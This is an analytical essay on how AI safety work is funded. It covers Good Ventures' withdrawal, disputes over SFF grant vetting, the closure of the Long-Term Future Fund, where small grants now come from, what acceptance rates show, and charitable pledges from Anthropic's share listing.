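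Habryka replied that Good Ventures' limits gave founders a strong reason not to work with the political right. He also thought that Open Philanthropy's staff never came across most of the people who could do good work with the right, partly because of choices the two organisations had made. He argued that a referral to another donor was worth much less than a recommendation to Good Ventures. He was surely right about this, since Good Ventures paid for almost everything Open Philanthropy proposed, while other donors turned down most of the grants it referred.

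They also disagreed about how much the other donors mattered. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, but Muehlhauser said this was untrue, especially for AI policy. Other donors gave more than $100 million on Open Philanthropy's advice in 2024. If Good Ventures gave $600 million, the other donors' share was about 14% of the total. Habryka wanted to count only the part of each gift that Open Philanthropy had caused, and crediting it with half of the other donors' money would reduce their share to about 8%. Good Ventures was the donor that mattered to most applicants under either calculation.

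People on the forum tried to settle the political question from grant records, without much success. When one person called Habryka's claim false, others asked for evidence. They found a 2021 grant to an arm of the American Conservative Union for criminal justice reform, three grants to the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian roots, for immigration policy, and support for a conservative-leaning think tank in Norway. None of these concerned American AI policy. Someone then had a language model search the 2024 grants for any to right-leaning American groups, and it found none. But less than a year had passed since the change, and the model's other answers were poor.

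### The effect on SFF's next round

SFF was an obvious place for the affected organisations to turn. Its main round in the second half of 2024 had twelve evaluators and one funder, Tallinn, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). One of the evaluators was Benjamin Todd, whose estimates appeared earlier in the case for outside donors. He thought that in this round, organisations Good Ventures wouldn't support faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher.

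The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $19.86 million, well above its estimate of $5 million to $15 million. Todd attributed this to the good opportunities that Good Ventures had left unfunded, and thought the money still wasn't enough to fill the gaps. The overspend is weak evidence for his explanation, because SFF often exceeds its estimates. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* shows that six of the nine earlier rounds also exceeded the top of their estimates, and that the first round of 2023 distributed $21 million against an expected $10 million.

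Zvi Mowshowitz, another evaluator, found that the round had more than twice as many applications as in 2021, and that they were better. He wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024) that essentially every applicant wanted to expand. Some had presumably lost Good Ventures' support, but the round would have been more competitive anyway because the whole field had grown after ChatGPT.

Todd's estimate also includes groups that did not get Open Philanthropy's money for reasons other than the withdrawal. Habryka added that METR and the Alignment Research Center had mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest. Both were strong competitors for other funders' money. The withdrawal therefore worsened an existing shortage, and it could hurt a small group that had never applied to Good Ventures, because more applicants were now competing for the same money at SFF.

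### SFF's 2026 round

Two years later SFF had its own dispute. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder of the main 2026 round, which again had Main, Fairness and Freedom tracks. The evaluators narrowly met SFF's timetable, with results on the last day of September, and the total of $63.13 million was more than twice the top of SFF's estimate. Manifund reports that the Main Track directed $13.49 million, within its expected range, and the Fairness Track $8.02 million, twice the top of its range. The artificial evaluator that averages the others' views directed another $10.40 million, and the Freedom Track directed the rest.

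On 9 September, before the results came out, Ethan Ashkie, head of Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the process, acknowledged that it had caused "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". SFC had also declined to carry out some of the grants evaluators recommended.

Ashkie's statement gave two reasons for refusing grants. SFC didn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains more generally that SFC considers itself responsible for the effects of the grants it helps to arrange, and so is free to refuse any it thinks would do more harm than good.

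SFC sought advice on disputed cases from organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding, and nine agreed to help. Four allowed SFC to name them: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. SFC asked the nine organisations to give a positive or negative opinion on each of 30 to 35 proposed grants, or to abstain.

SFC initially told evaluators and Speculators that this panel voted on grants and could approve or veto them. SFC later corrected this. The panel only advised and had no formal role in the S-process. The mistake came from confusion inside SFC, for which Ashkie took responsibility. SFC could still refuse a grant after reading the panel's opinions, so a negative opinion may have carried a lot of weight. Neither SFF's account nor Manifund's gives the number of grants that SFC refused.

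Some evaluators had reason to object. The S-process lets one trusted enthusiast get a project funded despite everyone else's doubts, and SFC had added a point at which those doubts could stop it. The advisers also had their own interests, since FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety had both received SFF money in 2025 and were commenting on possible competitors. But they knew the field well, and organisations working in it would suffer if a reckless project discredited the field.

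SFC tells evaluators how many opinions were positive and negative, but only its own staff and the funders see who said what. This lets the members speak freely, but it also prevents an applicant from finding out whether a rival objected, or answering the objection.

On 3 October SFF withdrew a grant recommendation for an individual because of public statements it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". SFF said it learned of the statements after announcing the results. The person had already received a Speculation Grant, but the funders would not pay the remainder. Manifund doesn't describe the statements or give the recipient's side, so readers can't tell whether the statements were related to the rule about violence.

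SFF's published account attributes the refused grants to SFC, and the October decision to SFF and its funders together. Nothing in it suggests that Moskovitz asked for either, although he joined SFF in the round when the grants were refused and had complained in 2024 about paying for people he disliked.

The rule about inflaming public discussion concerns the work SFF would be paying for, so it is closer to ordinary donor choice. It can still do harm because it is vague. A group planning a protest or a blunt advertising campaign can't easily tell what would break the rule, and may tone down its plans more than SFC would want. Refusing to work with people who advocate violence is steering by the test above, because it concerns conduct outside the project, but few people would object to it.

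### Conditions that grantees can read

Some funders outside AI safety have used written terms to restrict what grantees say. According to the Sigrid Rausing Trust's *Statement*, the trust's grant agreements forbid recipients to glorify violence or use inflammatory or discriminatory language, and allow the trust to cancel a grant if they do. After the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023 and the bombardment of Gaza that followed, the trust reviewed all its grantees' websites and social media. It found that a small number had broken the terms, and it cancelled grants.

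That condition is more intrusive than any on record at Coefficient or SFF. The trust searched everyone's public statements, not just those that came to its attention. But its grantees had agreed to the terms in advance and could ask a lawyer what "inflammatory" meant, whereas SFC announced its two standards in September, almost five months after applications had closed.

The conditions that AI safety funders publish are mostly mundane, such as SFF's default rule that grantees make their results open. Informal pressure would be harder to see. Habryka had the impression that FAR AI was unhappy with Open Philanthropy for pushing it to spend more time training newcomers and less on research that FAR AI considered important. This account is second-hand and comes from a critic, but one would expect such pressure from a funder whose staff, by their own account, try to improve projects as well as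 choose them. A suggestion that one grantee takes as good advice could feel like an order to another that has no alternative source of funding.

### What other donors conclude

When a well-informed funder like Coefficient refuses a project, other donors might reasonably assume that something is wrong with it. The 2024 withdrawal was an unusual chance to test this, because Good Ventures had said publicly that the work was valuable and that it hoped others would pay for it.

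Some donors supported work that Open Philanthropy didn't. The Navigation Fund supported the insect research, and Lightcone found its own donors. SFF gave $2.7 million to the Center for AI Safety and its political arm, neither of which Open Philanthropy was funding at the time. Other philanthropists also declined most of the funding opportunities Open Philanthropy sent them. These examples suggest that large donors decide independently at least some of the time. They don't show what happened to smaller or less well-known groups, which had fewer ways of proving their quality to donors who didn't know them.

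The missing list made things harder for those groups. A commenter pointed out that other funders and small donors needed to know which areas were losing money. Moskovitz chose to be "less legible" because he expected people to attack every detail he gave them. That protected his time, but an organisation that lost its grant couldn't easily prove that Good Ventures had left its field rather than judged its work poor. Muehlhauser's correction helped a little by stating that a refusal often had nothing to do with quality.

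Grantees believe that a funder's name influences others. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, FAR AI called its list of backers "a strong vote of confidence" in its research. A donor who took that at face value might assume that all five funders had judged the research independently, even if some had relied on the others' judgements.

### Keeping quiet

After Habryka described how people around Open Philanthropy had reacted to the withdrawal, Moskovitz accepted that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He hadn't wanted this and promised to try to reduce it. He explained that he was relying on Habryka's knowledge of how people felt, because he didn't work in the same offices. This evidence of self-censorship is therefore one well-placed critic's impression, which the donor found believable, rather than two independent observations.

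Another critic, who was less troubled than Habryka by political caution, described a similar culture in AI policy. The critic said people close to Open Philanthropy were expected to check with others before doing anything bold, and were criticised more for acting than for doing nothing. The critic also claimed that Open Philanthropy had tried to stop or restrain several attempts to explain AI risk directly to politicians, usually because it thought the people making them were too inexperienced. The critic conceded that some of this gatekeeping may have prevented harm, and that it had become less severe. Together with the Washington researcher who would speak to a reporter only anonymously, these accounts make it likely that some grantees hold back, though no published survey shows how many.

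However, people criticised Good Ventures at length, many under their own names, in the same forum discussion where Moskovitz was answering questions. Habryka said that its grants as a whole were bad for the world. Two years later, Moskovitz still put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, which Habryka runs. At the platform's standard 3% fee, Lightcone would earn up to $150,000 from that money.

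Even very harsh criticism didn't permanently end Habryka's relationship with Open Philanthropy. But he had already lost its funding when he made his sharpest remarks, and he could raise a million dollars elsewhere. The head of a small policy group with one funder would risk much more by criticising that funder, so forum arguments mostly show what people with little left to lose are willing to say.

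### Depending on one donor

Moskovitz thought his power came from the lack of other funders, not from formal control. He offered to leave Open Philanthropy's board or to expand it to dilute his vote. Neither step would have changed much for an organisation that got most of its income from Good Ventures. Todd thought the groups Good Ventures could support often got 80% of their money from it.

Suppose an institute spends $5 million a year, of which one donor provides $4 million. If that donor leaves, the others have to give five times as much to keep the institute at the same size. In general, they must multiply their giving by 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of the budget the main donor provided. They have to double their giving if that share was half, and increase it by only a quarter if the share was a fifth. A few existing supporters might manage the smaller increase between them.

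A funder's ordinary choice about where to give can be close to an order for a grantee that depends on its money. Good Ventures was entitled to stop funding work its owners didn't believe in, and even Habryka didn't dispute that the money was theirs. An institute that got 20% of its budget from Good Ventures could have disagreed and carried on, but one that got 80% had to drop the work or replace most of its budget.

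FAR AI is the usual example of a group that has avoided depending on a single large funder. It secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, and its main supporters were Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. FAR AI expects this mix to protect its independence and help it survive changes in funding as it expands its research staff from 15 to more than 30.

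The announcement doesn't say how much of the $30 million each of the five supporters gave, and the split may have been very uneven. SFF gave at most $919,000, or about 3%. Schmidt Sciences' 27 grants in 2025 averaged around $370,000, and the AI Safety Fund had little more than $10 million for all its grantees over several years. CSET is an unusual source of grants because it began with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Unless one of the smaller supporters made an exceptionally large award, Coefficient probably provided most of the money.

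If Coefficient stopped funding FAR AI, FAR AI's other funders could decide quickly whether to give more because they already know its work. Organisations can also reduce their dependence by spending less. A group that gets half its income from Coefficient could in principle do without that money by halving its budget, though it would have to lay people off or cut their pay. A group that relies on a foundation outside the field with different priorities may drift towards those priorities.

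## Whether good small projects go unfunded

A researcher who needs $30,000 for six months' work is unlikely to get it from Coefficient Giving, whose average grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million. People seeking less than about $250,000 mostly rely on smaller funders, and the LTFF, once the best known of these, has closed. Newer funders make far more small grants than the LTFF ever did, but they don't all support the same kinds of people.

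### Why small grants are costly

Before paying anyone, a grantmaker needs to know whether the applicant is honest and competent, whether the project could do harm, and whether the payment is legal. Answering these questions can take nearly as long for a $30,000 grant as for a $3 million one. A small project may even be harder to check, because a new researcher has no accounts, board or earlier grants to examine.

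Suppose a $3 million grant takes 40 hours of staff time at $100 an hour. The cost is $4,000, or about 0.1% of the grant. If a $30,000 grant also takes 40 hours, the same $4,000 is 13% of the total.

For a funder with plenty of staff and little money, the small grant would be the better choice as long as it did about 13% more good per dollar. But Coefficient's staff say they are short of grantmakers, not money, so the relevant measure for them is the good done per hour of work. This is the size of the grant times the good it does per dollar, divided by the hours it takes. The table compares the $30,000 grant with a $3 million grant that takes 40 hours.

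| Hours spent on the $30,000 grant | Staff cost as a share of the grant | Dollars granted per hour | Good per dollar needed to match the $3 million grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 13% | $750 | 100 times as much |
| 10 | 3.3% | $3,000 | 25 times as much |
| 4 | 1.3% | $7,500 | 10 times as much |
| 1 | 0.3% | $30,000 | 2.5 times as much |

The last column assumes that money does no good if staff have no time to grant it. In practice they usually grant it a year later, so the small grant doesn't need to be quite as much better as the column shows. Even so, a large funder loses a lot by investigating small requests as thoroughly as large ones.

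Rejected applications add to the time each grant takes. If a fund supports 8 applicants out of 100 and spends 20 minutes on each application, reading alone takes about four hours per grant.

Some small grants are probably many times better per dollar than a typical large one. EA Funds argues that a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens, and that applicants who can't get money in time may choose something safer, such as a PhD. It also expects most early-stage grants to achieve little or nothing, but an occasional big success to make up for the rest. Nobody can identify the big successes in advance, so more checking would help only up to a point.

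Software can reduce the hours spent reviewing proposals. Stanford's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a test, outside AI safety, in which an AI system ranked a pool of research proposals for about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process. The system was as good as generalist reviewers at picking out the proposals that Stanford later funded. The saving is useful, but a system that scores well by agreeing with past decisions may also repeat past mistakes.

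A large funder can also pay another organisation to make small grants. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact $25.6 million after only one investigation, and BlueDot has since made more than 1,200 grants, though it has other donors too. Coefficient's staff don't have to read the applications, but Coefficient still influences who gets the small grants because it chose BlueDot.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

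The LTFF used to be the obvious place to apply for someone with a small project and no contacts among funders. Manifund reports that the LTFF made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024, worth about $5 million to $6 million. In 2025 it made 20, worth $1.2 million, and in August 2026 it closed.

In 2023 the LTFF was short of money. EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023) announced that the fund had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its funding bar. The managers had judged these projects worth supporting and expected to fund several of them after raising more money.

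A lack of money can't explain the closure in 2026. At the time, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) still had about $3.7 million, three times what it gave away in 2025, and applicants were waiting for decisions.

In *Closing the LTFF*, one of the departing managers blames part of the trouble on the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. Most grants caused the Centre no difficulty, but many of those the manager found most exciting were for individuals, companies, or work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy. These took "disproportionate time" and exposed the Centre to legal or reputational risk. The manager gradually began to rule out grants that would be awkward for the Centre to handle. They thought this trade was reasonable for the Centre but didn't want to keep making it.

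The LTFF deliberately relied on managers who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations, hoping they would judge similar work well. By 2026 several of them thought their other work was more valuable than grantmaking. They also felt less needed, since other funders had set up programmes that could handle large numbers of applications.

Unlike Luke Muehlhauser at Coefficient, the departing manager doubts that evaluators' time is the main obstacle to spending large sums well. The manager thinks the field has a greater need for people who notice important considerations that others underrate, and that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to develop that insight. That may be true of the field as a whole, but at the LTFF money sat unspent while applicants waited, and the manager concedes that small grants benefit greatly from dedicated staff.

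The managers planned to spend about $2.8 million of the remaining money on existing applicants, mainly through the first Lightcone Commons round. Lightcone imported nearly all the applications for which it had the applicants' permission, and waived its fees on the LTFF's contribution. The other $0.9 million or so went to the new Transformative AI Fund. The managers didn't transfer the LTFF's name, because they thought its reputation depended on the judgement of particular people.

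The Transformative AI Fund's head, Lowe Lundin, previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. The fund takes applications at any time, including for ideas no funder has asked for, and doesn't expect to make grants above about $1 million. It can still fund individuals, companies and policy projects, and the Centre for Effective Altruism is working on easier ways to handle those grants. The fund has promised its first quarterly report by the end of the year.

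Its opening balance would pay for only about 36 grants of $25,000, so it needs to raise more. A decision in Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* makes this harder. The charity, which helps donors choose where to give, won't apply its evaluation of the LTFF to a fund with a new team and a different scope. It has also removed Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund from its platform because Longview is closing it. Members of the public who gave through these two funds now need an alternative, and the most obvious one has no track record yet.

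### Where small grants come from now

The table shows the main options on 1 November 2026, based on Manifund's bulletin.

| Source | Size of grant | Time to a decision | Given in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | 5 days on average | Most of BlueDot's 1,249 grants |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | Usually $20,000 to $200,000 | 12 days on average | Most of BlueDot's $9.1 million |
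| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | About 4 weeks | Not published |
| Manifund, all projects | Up to $500,000 | Often days | $7.05 million to about 167 projects |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not published | First response within 21 days | Not published |
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000 to $150,000 | 6–8 weeks or longer | Not published |
| Lightcone Commons | No set range | About 2 months | About $45 million expected |

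BlueDot gave more in the first ten months of 2026 than the LTFF gave in a typical year. By 1 November it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, all but 27 of them in 2026. 1,181 of the grants were Rapid Grants, which totalled $3.50 million and averaged about $3,000 each. The other 95, presumably Career Transition Grants, averaged about $59,000.

Applying for a Rapid Grant takes about 15 minutes. Applying for a standard Coefficient grant takes about 20 hours, which would be a lot of unpaid work for a grant of a few thousand dollars.

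BlueDot's two older programmes don't fully replace the LTFF. Rapid Grants are much smaller than the LTFF's median AI safety grant of about $25,000, and Career Transition Grants are for people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Neither is much use to an independent researcher who already works in the field and needs $60,000 for another year. The new Seed Grants come closer, because they support new projects for 6 to 12 months. BlueDot also introduces their recipients to larger funders, including Coefficient and Longview. But there is no published total for Seed Grants, so outsiders can't tell how many LTFF-style projects they support.

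Manifund's donations in 2026 averaged about $42,000 per project, but its regrantors' 331 grants up to July 2026 averaged about $15,000. Manifund's records include $500 for emergency travel to a conference and $150,000 to keep Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, going until it could find longer-term funding. The Falcon Fund, which one of the regrantors runs on Manifund, made five grants worth $140,000 in its first five months.

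The GTR AI Safety Fund asks applicants for a CV and a proposal of one to three pages. It supports individuals and new organisations anywhere in the world, and will pay for anything from initial research or computing time to several years of building an organisation. Its foundation had already funded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and Safe AI Germany. The fund lists only four team members, so it may struggle if many people apply.

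Lightcone Commons could become the largest source of small grants, but evaluators have a financial reason to prefer larger ones. Their pay depends only on how much money they direct, so an evaluator earns the same for directing $3 million to three organisations as to a hundred researchers, although assessing the researchers would take much longer. Lightcone Commons recognises that many of the most effective grants are small, and evaluators who care about the results may accept lower pay per hour to assess them.

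Lightcone Commons posted a report on its first round in November. The one award already known, to Manifold Markets, was slightly too large to count as a small-project grant. Lightcone's second round was due to close in mid-December. Oliver Habryka hopes to reduce the average wait to two or three weeks in early 2027, which would be close to the wait for BlueDot's Career Transition Grants.

### What acceptance rates can show

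The clearest public evidence of demand comes from grantmaking.ai, a project based at Manifund that gave away $1 million in July 2026. It received 581 applications, of which 143 failed an initial screening. Reviewers endorsed 91 applications, and the project funded 33, with grants averaging about $30,000.

The Corrigibility Research Fund, which Max Harms manages for Lightcone Infrastructure, had a similar acceptance rate. A corrigible AI system is, roughly, one that accepts and supports human correction. In August 2026 more than 100 people asked the fund for about $2.5 million in total. *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* announced eight awards worth $132,000, ranging from $1,500 for a pilot study by a palliative care doctor to $35,000 for a test of how corrigible AI models are.

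Other funders turn away about as many people. The Alignment Project, the British pooled fund, supported 60 of more than 800 applicants, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) lists 42 winners from 654 applications to the writer Scott Alexander's programme, which covers many causes besides AI.

| Round | Applications | Endorsed or shortlisted | Funded | Share of all applications funded | Share of endorsed or shortlisted funded |
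|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grantmaking.ai | 581 | 91 | 33 | 6% | 36% |
| Corrigibility Research Fund | Over 100 | About 25 | 8 | About 8% | About a third |
| Alignment Project | Over 800 | 101 | 60 | About 7% | 59% |
| ACX Grants | 654 | Not published | 42 | 6% | – |

These low acceptance rates could mean that most good projects go unfunded, or that most applications are bad. In *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*, Harms puts about 75% of the applications in the "not promising" group on a first reading. Some came from obvious scammers. Many others seemed to be AI-generated, and Harms suspected that some applicants had just told an AI agent to find money. As applying gets easier, a fund's acceptance rate can fall even if the number of good projects stays the same.

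People also apply to several funds, so a fund's rejection rate can overstate the share of people who get no money. Suppose 100 people each apply to the same five funds, and each fund supports a different ten of them. Every fund rejects 90% of its applicants, but half of the people get money. If those 50 people are the only ones with good projects, every good project is funded.

A high acceptance rate wouldn't prove that good small projects get funded. A fund that invites applications only from people its staff already know may accept most of them and never hear from anyone else.

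Projects that reviewers endorsed but nobody funded are better evidence of a gap. Grantmaking.ai had at least 58 of them. Funding them all at the round's average grant size would have cost another $1.8 million, less than a thousandth of what the main AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. If many of them are as good as the reviewers thought, the field can easily afford to fund them.

However, an endorsement, unlike a grant, doesn't use money that could go to another project. Some of the 58 may have found funding elsewhere, since Lightcone imports applications from grantmaking.ai. Reviewers also often change their minds after a second look.

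Harms asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a separate opinion on 93 of the corrigibility applications. In 21% of cases, only one of them rated the application as promising. Harms usually agreed with Claude's assessment after more thought. As a result, Harms downgraded about 9% of the applications (more than a third of those Harms had first marked as promising) and upgraded about 4%.

That would leave roughly 20 promising applications. Harms funded eight, named nine more that other funders should consider, and said many of the rejected applicants deserved money. The fund could spend only $50,000 to $150,000 in the round, so its budget limited what Harms could fund. Harms encouraged many of the rejected applicants to try Lightcone Commons.

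The LTFF's paused grants in 2023 are stronger evidence than either of these rounds, because the managers had already decided that those projects deserved the fund's own money and would normally have paid for them. But the example is three years old, and BlueDot, the GTR fund and Lightcone Commons have since begun offering money to small AI safety projects.

### Timaeus and the trouble with success stories

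In August 2023 four Manifund regrantors gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a new AI safety research group that had no earlier funding. Timaeus grew and later merged into Resolution, the non-profit that won a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient in July 2026.

Manifund treats this like an early investment in a company. By its calculation, the $143,000 would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting in total. Manifund suggests that Timaeus could be the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this measure.

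The story is good evidence that a small early grant can help an organisation later win support from a very large funder. The 53-fold return is much less convincing, because a company's value estimates what its owners could gain, while a grant to Resolution is money that someone has to spend. Coefficient's grant shows that it has high hopes for Resolution, but doesn't show that Resolution has made AI safer.

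Only $108 million of the grant is unconditional. If Manifund's figure depends on the full amount, counting only the $108 million would reduce the return to about 36-fold, or $5.1 million, slightly less than the cost of all Manifund's regranting. Much of Resolution's appeal also comes from people who had no connection to Timaeus, including several founders from the UK AI Security Institute. Another funder might have supported Timaeus in 2023 if Manifund hadn't.

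Manifund told the story in an appeal for donations, alongside five other successes that it chose with an AI model's help. The examples vary a lot in how well they show that good projects go unfunded. Apollo Research had already raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF when Manifund's regrantors gave it $335,000, so it had other sources of funding.

Robert Long's case is stronger. Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, was about to look for a job when a regrantor offered $7,200 for five weeks' work, a grant Long called "absolutely clutch". A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and studied the welfare of one of Anthropic's models before the model was released. The newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk had a budget of $35,000 a year and no outside funding when regrantors gave it $38,000. It now has five full-time staff.

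Manifund's regrantors have supported about 200 projects, so six famous successes are about 3% of the total. Judging how much the money mattered also requires knowing what happened to similar projects that nobody funded. The grants may have made little difference if 3% of those projects did equally well, but they probably mattered a great deal if almost all of them stopped.

In a few years, someone could investigate whether good small projects go unfunded by comparing the 33 projects that the grantmaking.ai round funded with the 58 or more that reviewers endorsed but the round didn't fund. The funded projects were probably somewhat better to begin with, which would bias the comparison, but it would still be much more informative about small grants than another list of successes.

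### Who is still poorly served

The best-documented gap affects people in countries where it is hard to send money. Lightcone Commons warns applicants in India and Russia that it probably can't pay them, however good their work is. About 9% of applicants to the Corrigibility Research Fund were from South Asia, mostly India, and the fund now takes its applications through Lightcone. Some newer programmes exclude most of the world for other reasons. Mercor's safety fund, for example, accepts only applicants based in the United States or Britain and pays their institutions.

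BlueDot, Manifund and the GTR fund may be able to help some of these people. Paying them is certainly a problem, but nobody has published a count of good projects that funders approved and then couldn't pay for. Harms's grantees include people in Tokyo and Beijing, so being outside the usual countries isn't always an obstacle.

Small policy and advocacy groups face restrictions that funders acknowledge. Harms can't pay for political lobbying, and the LTFF's departing manager said policy work was among the things that had become too difficult. SFF's 2026 round has a rule against inflaming public debate, which may also deter groups planning blunt campaigns.

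Lightcone Commons has reduced this problem. It can fund 501(c)(4) organisations, American non-profits that can lobby much more freely than ordinary charities. The GTR fund also supports work on international agreements. A small advocacy group therefore has more funding options than in early 2026, but it still can't use some of the quickest ones.

There is less evidence for the claim that funders neglect independent researchers with unusual ideas. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complained that jobs and funding reward AI safety researchers for choosing modest problems. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, questioned whether ambition was the right thing to encourage. He was glad that the Alignment Research Center had tried its ambitious work, but thought the field had put too many people into another ambitious programme, which tries to understand models' internal workings in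 detail. Neither listed good proposals that funders had turned down.

Harms plausibly suggests that outsiders may lose out because it is easier to trust someone with a track record, so well-known people get more money than they should. Harms tried to correct for this but still felt unable to help brilliant outsiders who couldn't write a convincing application. However, unusual work does get funded. Manifund's regrantors gave $80,000 to a project on how AI systems might cooperate without communicating, and $40,000 to one researcher's attempt to build a new kind of world model. ILIAD, an organisation that supports foundational alignment research, has an open call that includes people outside universities. These examples don't show how many unusual researchers give up.

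Organisations that need between about $200,000 and $2 million a year may also have trouble getting funded. They are too big for BlueDot, and the Transformative AI Fund rarely gives more than $300,000. Coefficient's new call for founders starts at $200,000, but at that size it is for people starting something new, not for an existing five-person group. SFF makes awards in this range but takes six to eight months. Astralis and Macroscopic promised decisions within eight weeks in their joint call for grants of this size, but the call covered only one subject and closed in October.

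EA Funds thinks institutional funders already serve established organisations well, but several Manifund regrantors disagree. Apart Research, which trains people from more than 26 countries to do AI safety research, appealed urgently for help in 2025 because its funding was about to run out. It raised $135,000 on Manifund, including $115,000 from regrantors. One of them, Gavin Leech, wrote that three similar organisations also "struggle for institutional funding". Two other regrantors made a similar point about Lightcone Infrastructure, which had lost Good Ventures' support.

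These are informed opinions from people who were giving away money, so they deserve some weight. But large funders may have had good reasons to refuse, and neither they nor the regrantors have published the assessments that would settle the question. BlueDot, which was on Leech's list of organisations comparable to Apart, has since raised $71 million, so at least one group of this kind has found substantial institutional funding.

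## Money from AI companies and their staff

AI safety's next large donors are likely to be people who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away most of their shares, and many of its roughly 5,300 employees are now rich. A small part of this money would make the field much less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but little of it has reached charities yet. Its value also depends on the success of companies that many safety groups are trying to hold to account.

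### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic's listing raised a record $81.3 billion from 980 million shares sold at $83 each, and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80% of their personal shares, worth about $112 billion at the $83 share price. The company's listing documents call these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so the founders can legally change their minds. They haven't decided when they will give or to whom.

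About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each that a newer employee pledges. An early engineer who pledges $1 million in shares can therefore direct $4 million to charity. When the shares cost about $95, the news site TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company would add $53 billion. At $87.64 a share, the total would be about $70 billion.

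*Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the staff's combined shares at $232 billion, so they seem to have pledged about a tenth of what they own. Anthropic's match costs the staff nothing extra, but it costs the other shareholders money, as Weinberg points out in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline was the $83 listing price, so the first addition would come at about $124.50 a share. With that addition, the fund would be worth roughly $148 billion, twice its November value, after a 42% rise in the share price.

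Anthropic hasn't said when the fund will start making grants. The company's other recent commitments are mostly for causes besides AI safety. They include $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that helps non-profits use AI, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but Canelakes counts this as policy spending rather than charity.

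### When they can sell

Companies that list their shares usually make existing owners agree to a lock-up, a period in which they can't sell. According to Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026), Anthropic let its staff sell 10% of their shares on the first day. The table combines later dates from MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) with the final limits from Canelakes.

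| Date | Shares that become free to sell |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million, held by current and former staff and by directors and officers who aren't founders |
| 15 December 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Just after Anthropic reports its 2026 results | 1.7 billion |
| By mid-May 2027 | The rest of most holders' shares |
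| By mid-November 2027 | The rest of the founders' shares |

*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, so a safety group that is short of money this winter can't count on those shares. MarketWatch doesn't say how many of the shares released between December and February belong to staff.

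### The OpenAI Foundation, early investors and company grants

The OpenAI Foundation already owns its stake in OpenAI, so it doesn't have to wait for anyone to keep a pledge. AI Coachella Valley (2026) puts the stake at about 26% of the company, or roughly $220 billion. The dollar figure is a rough estimate based on OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March 2026, and the foundation probably couldn't sell so many shares at once without lowering the price.

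The foundation has spent very little of its stake so far. Manifund, citing a report in Inside Philanthropy, says that by late September the foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. Its goal of $1 billion in a year counts approved grant agreements, not money paid out. An annual payout of 5% of its stake would be about $11 billion.

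Some of the field's existing donors own or have owned shares in AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. A spokesperson said that he and Cari Tuna moved their stake to an unnamed non-profit in 2025 so they wouldn't profit personally. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million investment round in May 2021, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article about the field's finances. Neither Pollard nor the newsletter gives the current value of these stakes.

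Companies' direct grants to outside researchers are much smaller. Google DeepMind joined Schmidt Sciences and others in a 2026 funding call that offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of groups of AI systems. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business support the UK's Alignment Project.

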